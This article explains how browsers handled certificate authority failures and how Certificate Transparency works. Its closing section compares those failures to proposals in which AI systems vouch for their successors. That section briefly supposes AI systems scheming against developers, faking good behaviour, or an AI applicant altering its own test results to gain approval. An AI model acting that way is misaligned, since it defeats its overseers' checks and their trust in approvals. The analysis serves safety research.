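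| | Comodo, March 2011 | DigiNotar, summer 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controlled | One partner's account | All eight certificate authority servers |
| Certificates wrongly issued | 9, all known | At least 531, some never identified |
| Warning to Mozilla | The next day | None; Google told Mozilla in August |
| Known use against the public | None | Traffic from about 300,000 addresses |
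| Honest certificates at stake | 85,440 signed directly by one root | 183 under DigiNotar's own root, by Langley's count |

The last row is a rough comparison. EFF counted the Comodo certificates plus 120,000 domains served by intermediates under the same root, while Langley's figure leaves out the Dutch government's certificates and those that depended on Entrust. The gap in size is still very large. But Comodo had the advantage in every row, so we can't tell from these two cases alone which advantage mattered most.

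Several observers had expected an authority's size to determine whether browser makers would remove it. In March 2011, Schneier (2011) guessed in *Comodo Group Issues Bogus SSL Certificates* that browser makers would keep trusting Comodo because it would probably sue, and its customers might too. Appelbaum thought they feared losing users to any browser that still opened the affected sites, and that only a leaked root key would force a removal. He was wrong about the key, since browser makers removed DigiNotar five months later without any evidence that a key had leaked. His point about losing users was harder to test because DigiNotar was so small.

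*Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, by Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues, analysed about 1.5 million valid certificates from EFF's December 2010 scan and traced nearly all of them to a seller. Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo together held more than three quarters of the market, with Comodo holding 12%.

A common measure of market concentration adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. At the time, American competition authorities considered a market highly concentrated if it scored above 2,500. The certificate market scored 2,729, and the part of it with the strictest identity checks scored 5,343.

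Asghari and colleagues quote ENISA's view that the largest authorities may be "too large to fail", and suspect that pragmatism helped save them. This creates a perverse incentive, because the authorities whose failure would expose the most people have the least reason to fear removal. Cautious customers also have a reason to choose these authorities, since their certificates are less likely to stop working suddenly.

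A break-in at VeriSign in 2010 is some evidence that a large authority could keep quiet about a breach and survive. The public learned of it only in February 2012, when Reuters found it in a filing to the American financial regulator, and VeriSign's roots stayed in browsers. But VeriSign said it had no indication that the intruders had reached its certificate systems, and nobody produced forged certificates.

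Size probably did help Comodo. But Comodo could also offer a remedy that DigiNotar could not, because the attacker had exploited a privilege that Comodo could take away. Alden (2011) wrote in April that Comodo had stopped all of its partners from approving certificates and was doing the checks itself. DigiNotar's intruder had used the company's own servers, and no such change could have accounted for the forgeries already in circulation. That would have been reason enough to remove DigiNotar even if it had been candid. A browser maker that kept a larger authority in the same state would have left all of its users exposed.

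### What happened when a large authority failed

Browser makers eventually removed a market leader, Symantec, which by Google's count had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates at the start of 2015. In March 2017 Google accused Symantec of letting at least four outside companies have certificates issued without proper supervision, an arrangement close to the one that had failed at Comodo. Google put the number of doubtful certificates at 30,000 or more, while Symantec admitted to 127 and called Google's account exaggerated. Symantec already had a poor record, since test certificates it had issued for Google's domain names had turned up in public logs in 2015.

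Browsers were slow to withdraw trust from Symantec. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which issued replacements from its own systems. Chrome stopped accepting the older Symantec certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October, 19 months after Google's first announcement. Mozilla also planned to finish in October but postponed the last step because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used Symantec certificates.

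Symantec's removal shows that browser makers have been willing to remove a very large certificate authority, but it doesn't show that they could do so quickly. The removal took 19 months. Symantec's offence was poor supervision, and nobody had shown that an intruder was signing certificates with its keys. If one had been, 19 months would have been far too long. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days, but they have never had to remove an authority of Symantec's size that fast.

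In later cases browser makers used a gentler method. They rejected only certificates issued after a certain date, so existing ones could expire on schedule and customers had time to move. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would do this to Entrust, the company whose signatures had complicated DigiNotar's removal. The cut-off eventually became 11 November 2024. Chrome later did the same to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with a cut-off of 31 July 2025. Netlock had about 0.1% of the market in Asghari and colleagues' data, so its case doesn't test their argument.

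None of these three companies had suffered a known break-in on the scale of DigiNotar's. Google complained of repeated rule breaches and promised improvements that never came. One of Entrust's failures concerned revocation. In 2024 it issued some 26,000 certificates with a technical error and did not revoke them within the five days the rules allow, because its customers could not replace them that fast. The certificates were harmless, but browser makers could reasonably wonder whether Entrust would revoke dangerous ones on time.

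Rejecting only the certificates an authority issues after a cutoff date requires a date that the authority cannot falsify. An authority writes the start date into each certificate and can backdate it. Mozilla found in 2016 that WoSign, a Chinese authority, had backdated certificates to evade a ban on an outdated signature method. Mozilla still used the start date to phase out WoSign and its subsidiary StartCom, but threatened to remove both completely if it caught them backdating again. Chrome now uses the time when an independent public log recorded the certificate.

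Even when the dates are reliable, distrusting only certificates dated after a cut-off suits careless authorities better than compromised ones, because older certificates keep working and some may be forgeries. With DigiNotar, Mozilla used a date only to decide which warnings a user could override. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla thought the dates on the known forgeries were reliable, but acknowledged that an attacker who had obtained a signing certificate could have put any date on what he signed.

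### Certificates that expire sooner

A certificate also becomes invalid when it expires. The browser checks the expiry date against its own clock, so it needs no message from the authority that an interceptor could block. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum approved Apple's proposal to shorten the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47. Four browser makers and 25 authorities voted for it, five authorities abstained, and nobody voted against. The limit is now 200 days and will fall to 100 in March 2027.

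The DigiNotar attack gives an idea of how much short-lived certificates would help. The intruder created the Google certificate on 10 July 2011, and the mass interception ran from 4 to 29 August. A 47-day certificate would have expired around 26 August, sparing users only the last three days. Seven-day certificates would have expired at least a week before the mass interception began, even those from the last known batch of forgeries, on 20 July.

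This assumes that the intruder could not have given a certificate a later start date. Someone with full control of the signing software might have been able to do that, and could then have stockpiled short-lived certificates for later use. Short lifetimes therefore work best against a thief who has copied a website's private key and cannot sign anything new. They limit the damage from an intruder inside an authority only if the intruder loses access before stockpiling postdated certificates.

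The greater benefit of shorter certificate lifetimes may be that they make withdrawing trust from an authority less disruptive. A website owner has to renew a 47-day certificate about eight times a year, which is impractical by hand, so they will need software that requests and installs certificates automatically. Such software can often switch to another authority with a change of settings. If the Dutch government had been able to do this in 2011, it would have had much less reason to ask Microsoft for a week's delay.

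Old equipment may not support automatic renewal. With shorter certificate lifetimes, an authority that is out of service for several weeks could also bring down sites that would once have had months to renew. Automation does not reduce the number of sites that depend on a single authority. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates automatically, serves hundreds of millions of websites. If browser makers had to remove it at short notice, all its customers would need certificates from the remaining authorities at the same time.

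### Who may distrust an authority in the European Union

Private companies made all of these removal decisions. One reader of Mozilla's announcement about DigiNotar complained that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner. Veditz answered that DigiNotar had no right to be included in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. His answer would satisfy few authorities, because an authority removed from the major browsers cannot sell website certificates to the public.

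The European Union has since given some authorities a legal right to have browsers recognise their certificates. In June 2012, partly in response to DigiNotar, the European Commission proposed eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification and signatures. Article 45 of the revised law, which came into force on 20 May 2024, requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which come from authorities supervised by a member state, and to show users the website owner's identity.

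The accompanying Article 45a forbids browser makers to take measures contrary to this duty, but they may take precautions if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach affecting an identified certificate or set of certificates. They must report those concerns to the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

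Mozilla, EFF and more than 500 researchers opposed the draft in 2023. They feared that a government could get an authority approved, have it sign false certificates and intercept traffic across the Union, and that browser makers could not remove the authority. The Commission answered that people should be able to see who is behind a website, and that the law did not affect browsers' own security. Supporters of the draft also disliked letting a few mostly American companies decide which European authorities could do business.

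The DigiNotar case is a reason for caution about relying on supervisors. DigiNotar had been registered with OPTA as a provider of qualified signature certificates since 2003 and had passed its regular audits. OPTA did not supervise DigiNotar's website certificates, and it withdrew the registration 16 days after Microsoft first acted. The exception's wording could also cause trouble, because nobody could identify all of DigiNotar's forgeries, and a browser maker would therefore have to argue that "set of certificates" can mean every certificate an authority has issued. However, OPTA gave DigiNotar's trustee a hearing and a reasoned decision, which browser makers were not obliged to do.

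As a concession to the critics, the preamble to the final text leaves browser makers free to choose how they authenticate domains and encrypt traffic. On that reading, a browser can keep its own root store for the encrypted connection and use the qualified certificate only to display the owner's name. ETSI, a European standards body, has specified a two-certificate version that works this way. A false qualified certificate could then mislead users about who owns a site, but it would not let anyone intercept their traffic. The critics' fear would be justified if browsers had to accept qualified certificates for the connection itself.

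## Public logs: making a false certificate visible

Browser makers can't act on a false certificate until somebody finds it. DigiNotar's forged Google certificate existed for seven weeks before a user in Iran asked about a warning in Chrome. In 2011, Google engineers began work on Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public, append-only logs in which anyone can look up the certificates that authorities issue. CT can't stop an authority from signing a false certificate, but if browsers require evidence of logging, they will reject a forgery unless the attacker makes it public.

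*RFC 6962* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) described the original design. The industry has not adopted a 2021 revision, and today's logs and browsers still largely follow the 2013 design.

### How a certificate gets into the logs

The usual sequence is as follows:

1. A website owner requests a certificate, and the authority checks that the owner controls the domain.
2. The authority prepares a precertificate. This has the contents of the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The authority signs the precertificate and sends it to several logs.
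3. Each log verifies that the chain of signatures leads to a root on its list, and immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The SCT is a promise to add the certificate to the public record within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
4. The authority puts the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it.
5. When a user visits the site, the browser verifies the logs' signatures on the SCTs along with everything else. If there are too few valid SCTs, it refuses the certificate.
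6. Domain owners, or monitoring services that they hire, download the new entries and search them for certificates that the owners did not request.

A log does not check whether the applicant controls the domain. It rejects chains without a known root mainly to keep out spam, and it stores the whole chain so that an authority can't escape blame for what it signed. Laurie and colleagues count a wrongly issued precertificate as a wrongly issued certificate, so an authority is responsible even if it stopped at the precertificate.

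Because of the delay in step 3, a certificate works before it appears in the public record. Newer logs shorten this delay, and DeBlasio (2025) explained Google's decision to accept them in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. In the discussion below the announcement, Luke Valenta noted that such a log must include the certificate's position in the record when it returns the SCT, so little delay remains.

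### Proving that a certificate is in the log

An SCT is only a promise to add a certificate to the log, so outsiders need a way to check that the certificate was added. They could download the whole log, but this is impractical for most of them. Logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which allows a very short proof that a certificate is included.

The tree depends on a hash function, which turns any input into a short value, here 32 bytes long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so changing one letter of a certificate changes its hash. The log hashes each certificate, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value is left, the root hash. (The root hash is unrelated to an authority's root certificate.) The log regularly signs and publishes its latest root hash.

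Laurie and colleagues give an example with seven certificates, numbered 0 to 6 here. Each letter is a hash. Each hash above the bottom row of letters is computed from the two hashes below it, except *j*, which is the hash of certificate 6 alone.

```
                root
             /        \
           k            l
         /   \        /   \
        g     h      i     j
       / \   / \    / \    |
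      a   b c   d  e   f   |
      |   | |   |  |   |   |
      0   1 2   3  4   5   6
```

To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the log sends the three hashes *c*, *g* and *l*. Anyone who has the certificate and the signed root hash can then check the proof:

1. Hash certificate 3 to get *d*.
2. Hash *c* and *d* together to get *h*.
3. Hash *g* and *h* together to get *k*.
4. Hash *k* and *l* together, and compare the result with the signed root hash.

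If certificate 3 were missing from the tree, the log's operator would have to find other values that produced the same root hash, which is infeasible.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A proof for a log with *N* entries therefore needs at most log₂*N* hashes, rounded up. A billion is slightly less than 2³⁰, so 30 hashes are enough for a log of a billion certificates. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes up 960 bytes.

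### Catching a log that rewrites its records

DigiNotar's intruder deleted records from a database, and the investigators could not rule out that he had also restored old copies of the logs. The operator of a public log could in principle also delete entries or restore an old copy, so outsiders also need to check that the operator has only added entries.

Suppose an auditor saved the root hash, *k* in the diagram, when the log had four certificates. Once the log has seven, it sends the auditor *l*. The auditor hashes *k* and *l* together and compares the result with the new root hash. If they match, the first four certificates are unchanged. Replacing certificate 2 would have changed *c*, *h* and *k*, so hashing the auditor's saved *k* with *l* would no longer produce the new root hash.

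If the old tree had three certificates, its root hash came from *g* and *c*. The log then sends *c*, *d*, *g* and *l*. The auditor uses *g* and *c* to reproduce the old root hash, and all four values to calculate the new one. The maximum length of a consistency proof is one hash more than that of an inclusion proof, so 31 hashes are enough for a billion entries.

Consistency checks catch a log that shows everybody the same altered history. A dishonest operator could instead keep two trees, one with the forged certificate for the victims and one without it for the domain's owner. Entries would only be added to each tree, never changed or removed, so each would pass its own consistency checks. Laurie and colleagues expected people to compare the root hashes they had received, since two conflicting hashes signed by the same log would prove the fraud. They left the method of comparison to a later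 document.

Eight years later, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling conceded in the revised version, *RFC 9162*, that a log can get around the checks in this way, and that everyone must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. The system was meant to reduce blind trust in certificate authorities, but it requires some trust in the organisations that run the logs.

### What browsers demand

Browsers limit this trust by requiring SCTs from more than one log operator. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones. At least two operators must run these logs, and at least one log must still have Google's approval when the browser checks. Apple has similar rules. Chrome has applied its requirement to all new certificates since 2018, while Firefox did not require SCTs on desktop computers until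 February 2025.

Chrome requires the signed promises but not the Merkle proofs. Asking a log for a proof during each visit would slow the connection and could reveal to the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Auditors can check later whether the operator kept its promises, but by then the user may already have sent a password.

With logging, the acceptance rule becomes:

*The browser accepts k for n if at least one authority in S has signed the pair (n, k), and at least two log operators have promised to publish the certificate.*

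The logs accept certificates from every authority on their lists, so the new condition does not reduce the number of authorities that can sign for mail.google.com. But it does make a secret forgery much harder, because a government that orders an authority to sign a false certificate must now also get two log operators to hide it, or the authority's signature on it will be public.

An installed copy of Chrome stops requiring SCTs after 70 days without security updates or a fresh list of logs. Google does this so that new logs can come into use without breaking old browsers. But whoever controls a user's network could try to turn the requirement off by blocking updates for ten weeks. Mozilla had a similar fear in 2011, that attackers would block its security updates.

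Other software may give no protection. Some apps use old copies of Google's list of logs that are no longer updated. Google warns that these copies include two imitation logs whose signing keys anyone can obtain, so any certificate can pass the apps' check without appearing in a real log. Google planned to break such apps temporarily from July 2026 to get their developers' attention.

### DigiNotar's Google certificate with logging in force

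Suppose all browsers had required SCTs in 2011, and DigiNotar's intruder had created the \*.google.com certificate on 10 July but kept it out of the logs. When the mass interception began on 4 August, every up-to-date browser would have refused the certificate. The interceptor could still have blocked people's access to Gmail, but could not have read their mail unless they used old or unusual software. In reality, only Chrome refused the certificate, because it had a built-in list of Google's keys.

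The intruder could also have logged the certificate without breaking into a log or using DigiNotar's software again, because anyone may submit a certificate that leads to a known root. The certificate need not contain the SCTs, because a server can send them separately when a browser connects. The browser would then have accepted the certificate, as browsers other than Chrome did in 2011.

But the forged certificate would have been public within about a day of being logged. If the intruder had logged it when he made it, Google would have had more than three weeks to find it before the mass interception started. A cleverer attacker would have waited and logged it on 4 August, just before using it. The attack would then have lasted until the log published the entry, Google noticed it, and browser makers blocked it. If those steps had taken three days, most of the 25 days of interception would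 not have happened.

This works for Google because Google watches the logs. The intruder also forged certificates for much smaller organisations, such as the Iranian link-sharing site Balatarin. If nobody at Balatarin had been watching the logs, a logged forgery could have worked until it expired.

DigiNotar's business ended because nobody could list the forgeries, and logging would have helped with that too. Any forgery that worked in a browser would have had a log entry outside the intruder's reach. DigiNotar could have searched the logs for its own name and compared the results with its orders. Browser makers could have searched the logs too, so the company would have had trouble keeping the breach quiet from July until late August.

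Public logs would have helped less in Comodo's case, because Comodo found the nine false certificates within hours. But the public would probably have known about them by the next day instead of eight days later, and Appelbaum would not have had to work out what had happened from serial numbers in browser code.

### Symantec's test certificates

Public logs had their first major success in September 2015, when Google used them to find a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued it as a test. Chrome had required logging since the start of that year, but only for certificates with the strictest identity checks, such as this one.

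Symantec first reported 23 such test certificates. Google searched the logs and found more, and after another audit Symantec raised the number to 187. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, and the affair contributed to browser makers' later decision to remove the company. The certificates do not seem to have led to any attack. The important difference from DigiNotar was that outsiders could check the authority's own account of what it had issued, which turned out to be wrong.

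Google was an unusually capable victim, though. It had designed the system, ran some of the logs and had strong reason to check them for certificates issued in its name.

### Eighteen months in the logs: the 1.1.1.1 certificates

Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for many websites, is almost as capable. It runs public logs and offers its customers a service that alerts them to new certificates for their domains. It also operates a free DNS service at the numerical address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up websites. A certificate can name a numerical address instead of a domain, and devices that send encrypted DNS queries to 1.1.1.1 rely on a certificate of this kind.

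Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists twelve certificates that Fina, a Croatian authority, issued for that address without permission. Fina issued the first on 18 February 2024 and the last on 26 August 2025. Each was valid for a year, and Fina put them all in public logs. The first public notice that Cloudflare could find was a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. If Fina logged the first certificate when it issued it, as is usual, the entry had been public for 561 days by then.

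Fina revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour. The other seven lasted longer:

| Issued | Revoked | Days in between |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 42 |
| 4 October 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 33 |
| 15 October 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 22 |
| 24 May 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 102 |
| 28 June 2025 | 18 July 2025 | 19 |
| 18 July 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 48 |
| 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 9 |

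Somebody at Fina revoked three certificates within five minutes on the morning of 6 November 2024, ten months before anyone complained. Fina then issued more certificates for the same address, so its staff evidently did not think the address was the problem.

#### Who trusted Fina

Microsoft accepted Fina's certificates by default, so software that relied on Windows' root store was exposed. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not accept them by default. Fina was on the European Union's list of trusted providers. The security blog Unmitigated Risk counted about 201 unexpired certificates from the Fina authority involved, less than 0.00002% of all certificates, and argued that this fell well short of Microsoft's requirement that an authority offer broad value to its customers. Even a rarely used authority can sign for any name, so including Fina put Windows users at risk for very little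 benefit.

An attacker would still have needed the private key and a way to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1. Fina said that the keys never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify either claim. Cloudflare found no signs that anyone had diverted the address's traffic on the wider Internet, but acknowledged that it could not have seen an interception inside a user's own network. An attack seems unlikely, since the certificates also contained made-up names such as test1.hr and an invented company, TEST D.D.

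#### Why Cloudflare missed them

Cloudflare wrote, "We failed three times." Its alert system did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Even with that coverage, Cloudflare lacked an adequate filter for the huge number of legitimate certificates issued for the names it manages, and its staff could not review them all by hand. It had also not turned on alerts for all its domains because the alerts were so noisy.

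Two outsiders reported the certificates through Cloudflare's programme for security reports on 2 and 3 September, but staff misjudged both reports. Cloudflare reacted only when its staff saw a report on a public mailing list about Certificate Transparency later on 3 September. Microsoft blocked the certificates within eleven hours of that report, and Fina revoked the last of them within twenty hours.

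*Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described three of the certificates on Mozilla's security policy mailing list the same day. Others soon found more. One person noticed a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address belonging to the software company Oracle. Another ran a single search of a certificate database and found Fina certificates for private network addresses and for names containing spaces, both of which the rules forbid. These mistakes were easy to find once people had a reason to look at Fina.

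#### Fina's explanation

In *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic gave the authority's account and reported 13 certificates, including the one for Oracle's address. Staff had issued them to test the production system and had entered the addresses by mistake. Fina's written procedures had allowed such tests since June 2019 without specifying which names staff could use. Its internal reviews sampled customers' certificates but not test certificates. It also had no working software to check certificates for errors before issuing them, though other authorities routinely use such software. Fina completed its planned remedies in February 2026, after an audit by a firm it had not used before.

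Fina's regular auditors had visited every year without stopping the testing procedure. The public logs eventually exposed it, which is a point in favour of logging, but Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Most DNS software does not require SCTs, so the certificates would have worked in software that trusted Fina even if Fina had never logged them. Perincic disclosed that 33 valid Fina certificates of another type, for payment services, were not in any log. If Fina had made the same mistake with that type, nobody could have found it by searching the logs.

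One remedy is to require authorities to log certificates, in addition to having browsers reject unlogged ones. *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, published by Certera, a company that sells certificates, reports that authorities in Chrome's root store have had to log every website certificate since 15 June 2026. Such a rule would not have covered Fina, because Chrome did not accept it, and an intruder inside an authority would ignore the rule. Cloudflare's proposal that DNS software refuse unlogged certificates does not depend on authorities following a logging rule.

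### Relying on a hired monitor

Few website owners can process the logs themselves, so most who care will hire a monitoring service. They then depend on another party whose work they can't see. If the service reports no false certificates, the owner can't tell whether there were none or the service missed one.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) examines what owners could prove after finding a false certificate that their hired monitor had not reported. In one variant it analyses, the evidence shows whether the monitor reacted, so the owner can tell whether the monitor failed as well as the authority. Owners can also use this test to check a monitor at random, or to have several monitors check one another. The paper is a formal analysis of a protocol and gives no figures on how often real monitors miss certificates.

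A domain owner could run a simple random check by requesting unannounced certificates for its own domain and waiting for the alerts. If a monitor misses one certificate in ten, 20 such tests have about an 88% chance of revealing at least one miss (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it misses one in a hundred, the chance is only about 18%. The tests also have to resemble the attack. Cloudflare could have passed any number of tests with ordinary domain names and still have missed a certificate for the IP address 1.1.1.1.

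### Two checks before the certificate exists

Logs help only after an authority has signed. Two other safeguards, both newer than the 2011 attacks, apply before that.

The first is the Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record, a DNS record that names the authorities permitted to issue certificates for a domain. Google's record, for example, names Google's own authority. Since 2017, every authority that the main browsers trust has had to look up this record when asked for a certificate and refuse the request if it is not on the list. This comes close to the stricter rule that browsers lack, but authorities enforce it on themselves. Browsers do not check the record and could not easily do so, because an owner may change authorities while an older certificate is still valid.

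CAA might well have stopped the Comodo attack. If Comodo's central system had looked up the record for mail.google.com, and Google had named a different authority, the order would have failed regardless of what the attacker submitted through the partner's account. But if Comodo had left this lookup to partners, as it did with the domain test, the attacker would have skipped it. CAA would not have stopped the DigiNotar attack, because the intruder ran the signing software himself.

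The second is checking domain control from several places on the Internet, which became compulsory in stages during 2025. This would not have prevented either 2011 attack, because neither attacker tried to deceive the check. Comodo's attacker used an account that was exempt from it, and DigiNotar's intruder did not need to pass it.

Checking from several places now usually stops an attacker who can redirect traffic in only one part of the Internet from getting a false certificate, because the other checks reach the real site. But an attacker who controls every connection to the site's server can answer all the checks. A government could have that control if the site is hosted in its territory, and the authority would then issue a false certificate in good faith. The site owner's best chance of finding it would be to search the logs.

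## When AI systems vouch for other AI systems: the same structure

Several researchers expect that humans will eventually be unable to judge the most advanced AI systems themselves, and propose that trusted AI systems do it for them. Anyone who acts on a trusted system's approval is a relying party, like a browser's user. The approving system could act in good faith and still be fooled, much like a certificate authority whose checks an attacker intercepts.

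### A cautious agent and its mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an AI agent that hands a decision to a mentor when it is uncertain. Designers cannot list every disaster in advance, so Cohen and Hutter wanted an agent that would avoid even the disasters nobody had described to it.

The agent acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. It has a large set of world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world responds to actions, and it updates the probability of each as it learns. At every step it does the following:

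1. It takes the most probable world-models until together they cover a fixed share β of its belief, for instance 95%.
2. For each possible plan, it works out the expected reward under the worst of these models. It picks the plan whose worst case is best.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and works out how much reward the mentor would get.
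4. If the mentor would beat the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened and that the agent's world-models are complex enough to detect. The agent will never be the first to cause *E*, unless the mentor chooses the action, with a probability of at least

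1 − (1 − β) / *w*

Here *w* is the probability that the agent initially assigns to one particular world-model, which matches the real world until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If β is high enough, this model stays among those the agent considers, so any plan that leads to *E* has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor. This makes the agent extremely cautious. If *w* is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 for the theorem to guarantee 99% safety. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that no computer could run the agent with a realistic set of world-models.

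The theorem covers only the agent's actions, and Cohen and Hutter assume that people can trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe. If the mentor causes *E* even once, by mistake, and rewards continue, the agent learns that the gloomy model was wrong, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing *E* itself.

### From one mentor to a chain

An agent of this kind can come to outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns ½. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. They also expect, on informal grounds, that advanced agents would do better than human mentors on many tasks.

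Cohen and Hutter also allow the mentor to be "some known-safe policy", which could be another AI system. An agent that has outgrown its human mentor could therefore mentor a more capable agent, which could mentor the next. Cohen and Hutter do not propose such a chain, and somebody would have to establish that each agent was safe before it became a mentor.

If the previous mentor has to approve the next agent, its job is harder than the one the theorem requires. The theorem requires a mentor to act safely, but a chain of approvals requires it to tell whether another agent will act safely. Cohen and Hutter similarly point out that a mentor who watches an agent and steps in when necessary may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if it would never have taken those actions itself.

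### The case for letting AI systems oversee their successors

*Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* calls the general idea "alignment bootstrapping" and finds versions of it in the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also lists separate plans by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research.

An influential early version is iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed for tasks too large for one person to do or judge, such as designing a transit system. A person splits a question into smaller ones, has copies of the current AI system answer them, and combines the answers. The developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved system.

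This works if a person with several copies does better than one copy alone, because the system then always has a slightly better teacher. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the system can still learn from them. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations do better than individuals despite office politics, which copies of one system should not have.

The experiments used five small computing problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. A hand-written program took the human's place in splitting up the questions. The system learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

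Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not show whether people can split up messy real problems. The program also received guaranteed correct answers to the most basic questions, which nobody could provide about the safety of a new AI system. Even so, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of difficulty, because each right answer depended on several right answers from the level below.

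*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which a human, assisted by the model, inspects the model whenever it changes. This is close to vouching, although a human still takes part.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026, argues for going further. It says that developers who keep most decisions in human hands will find it harder and harder to compete, and that restraining untrusted AI systems will stop working once they are capable enough. People would then have to let AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors. It would be safest to start with systems barely capable enough for the job, because they are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming against their developers.

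If these systems were good enough, even if imperfect, they would make the next generation more trustworthy than themselves. Redwood Research calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". It tentatively estimates that, after a good start and with perhaps a month's lead over rivals, such systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. But it is unsure whether the basin is real, mostly sets aside the problem of scheming, and warns that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks".

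Much of the disagreement is about whether errors build up along the chain. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a discussion of Clymer's plan, gives the example of a system that imitates a researcher doing three months of work. That system builds one that can do six months of work, which builds one that can do twelve, and so on. Clymer thought each step would be small enough for a system to judge its successor, provided the successor was not faking good behaviour. Errors might compound if nobody was looking for them, but a varied population of systems could find and fix one another's faults.

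Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans, compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on until somebody is supposedly in charge of a government. Clymer replied that the humans at the start would not control the systems at the end, since "each step in the chain requires trust". This is a major concession, because no later safeguard would then catch a system that had wrongly gained that trust. Another participant objected that combining safe parts does not generally produce a safe whole.

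*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (2025) objects to the whole strategy because companies would be staking everything on an untried method to solve a problem of unknown difficulty. The objection is fair, but it would apply to almost any plan for building a superhuman system, including plans that keep humans in charge.

### Where the failures of 2011 could recur

DigiCert, which took over Symantec's certificate business, makes the comparison with web certificates in *The new trust architecture for AI*, calling certificates and related techniques "proven at internet scale over three decades" and a natural foundation for securing AI. DigiCert sells these products, and those three decades include the 2011 compromises. Neither Cohen and Hutter nor Christiano and colleagues discuss certificates, so the comparison with their proposals is an inference from the shared structure.

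| Part of the system | In a chain of AI vouchers | The failure of 2011 it could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The accepted set | All AI systems whose approval somebody acts on | Browsers accepted DigiNotar's signature on a certificate for Google |
| What each member may vouch for | A system tested on computer code might also approve medical advice | Almost no authority had a limit on the names it could sign for |
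| Delegated checking | A voucher relies on another system's test results | Comodo signed nine false certificates because it left the checks to a partner |
| Appointing new members | An approved system may approve others | Entrust's signatures gave DigiNotar's certificates a second path to acceptance |
| The record | A log of approvals and the reasons for them | DigiNotar's intruder deleted records, so nobody could list the forgeries |
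| Withdrawing approval | People stop relying on a voucher and on whatever it approved | The Dutch government needed a delay because it could not replace its certificates in time |

The row on delegated checking deserves the most attention, because a voucher could rarely test everything itself. If an AI voucher approves a new system when a separate testing program reports good results, an attacker who can write to that program's account does not need to deceive the voucher about anything else. The attacker might even be the AI system applying for approval, if it can reach the account that holds its own test results. Comodo's best remedy was to repeat the decisive check itself, and an AI voucher could likewise repeat a few of the most important tests.

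Approving an AI system that can vouch for others is riskier than approving an ordinary one. Unmitigated Risk's *Another Sleeping Giant* describes a later example from the web, in which the Turkish authority TÜRKTRUST issued an intermediate certificate that was then used to impersonate Google's domains. An AI voucher's approval should show whether the new system may approve others, as clearly as a web certificate does.

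Public logs would help less with AI vouchers than they do on the web. They could prevent a voucher from quietly changing its past approvals, but someone must also recognise false entries. Google can recognise false certificates for its own domains, but no one is as well placed to tell whether an approval of an AI system's judgement was wrong.

Withdrawing approval would also be harder. Revoking a certificate does not change the website, which can carry on with a new one. But if an unsound AI system helped train its successor, the successor keeps what it learned even after people stop trusting the trainer. People might have to retrain the successor or go back to an earlier version.

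### Ten links or 121 vouchers

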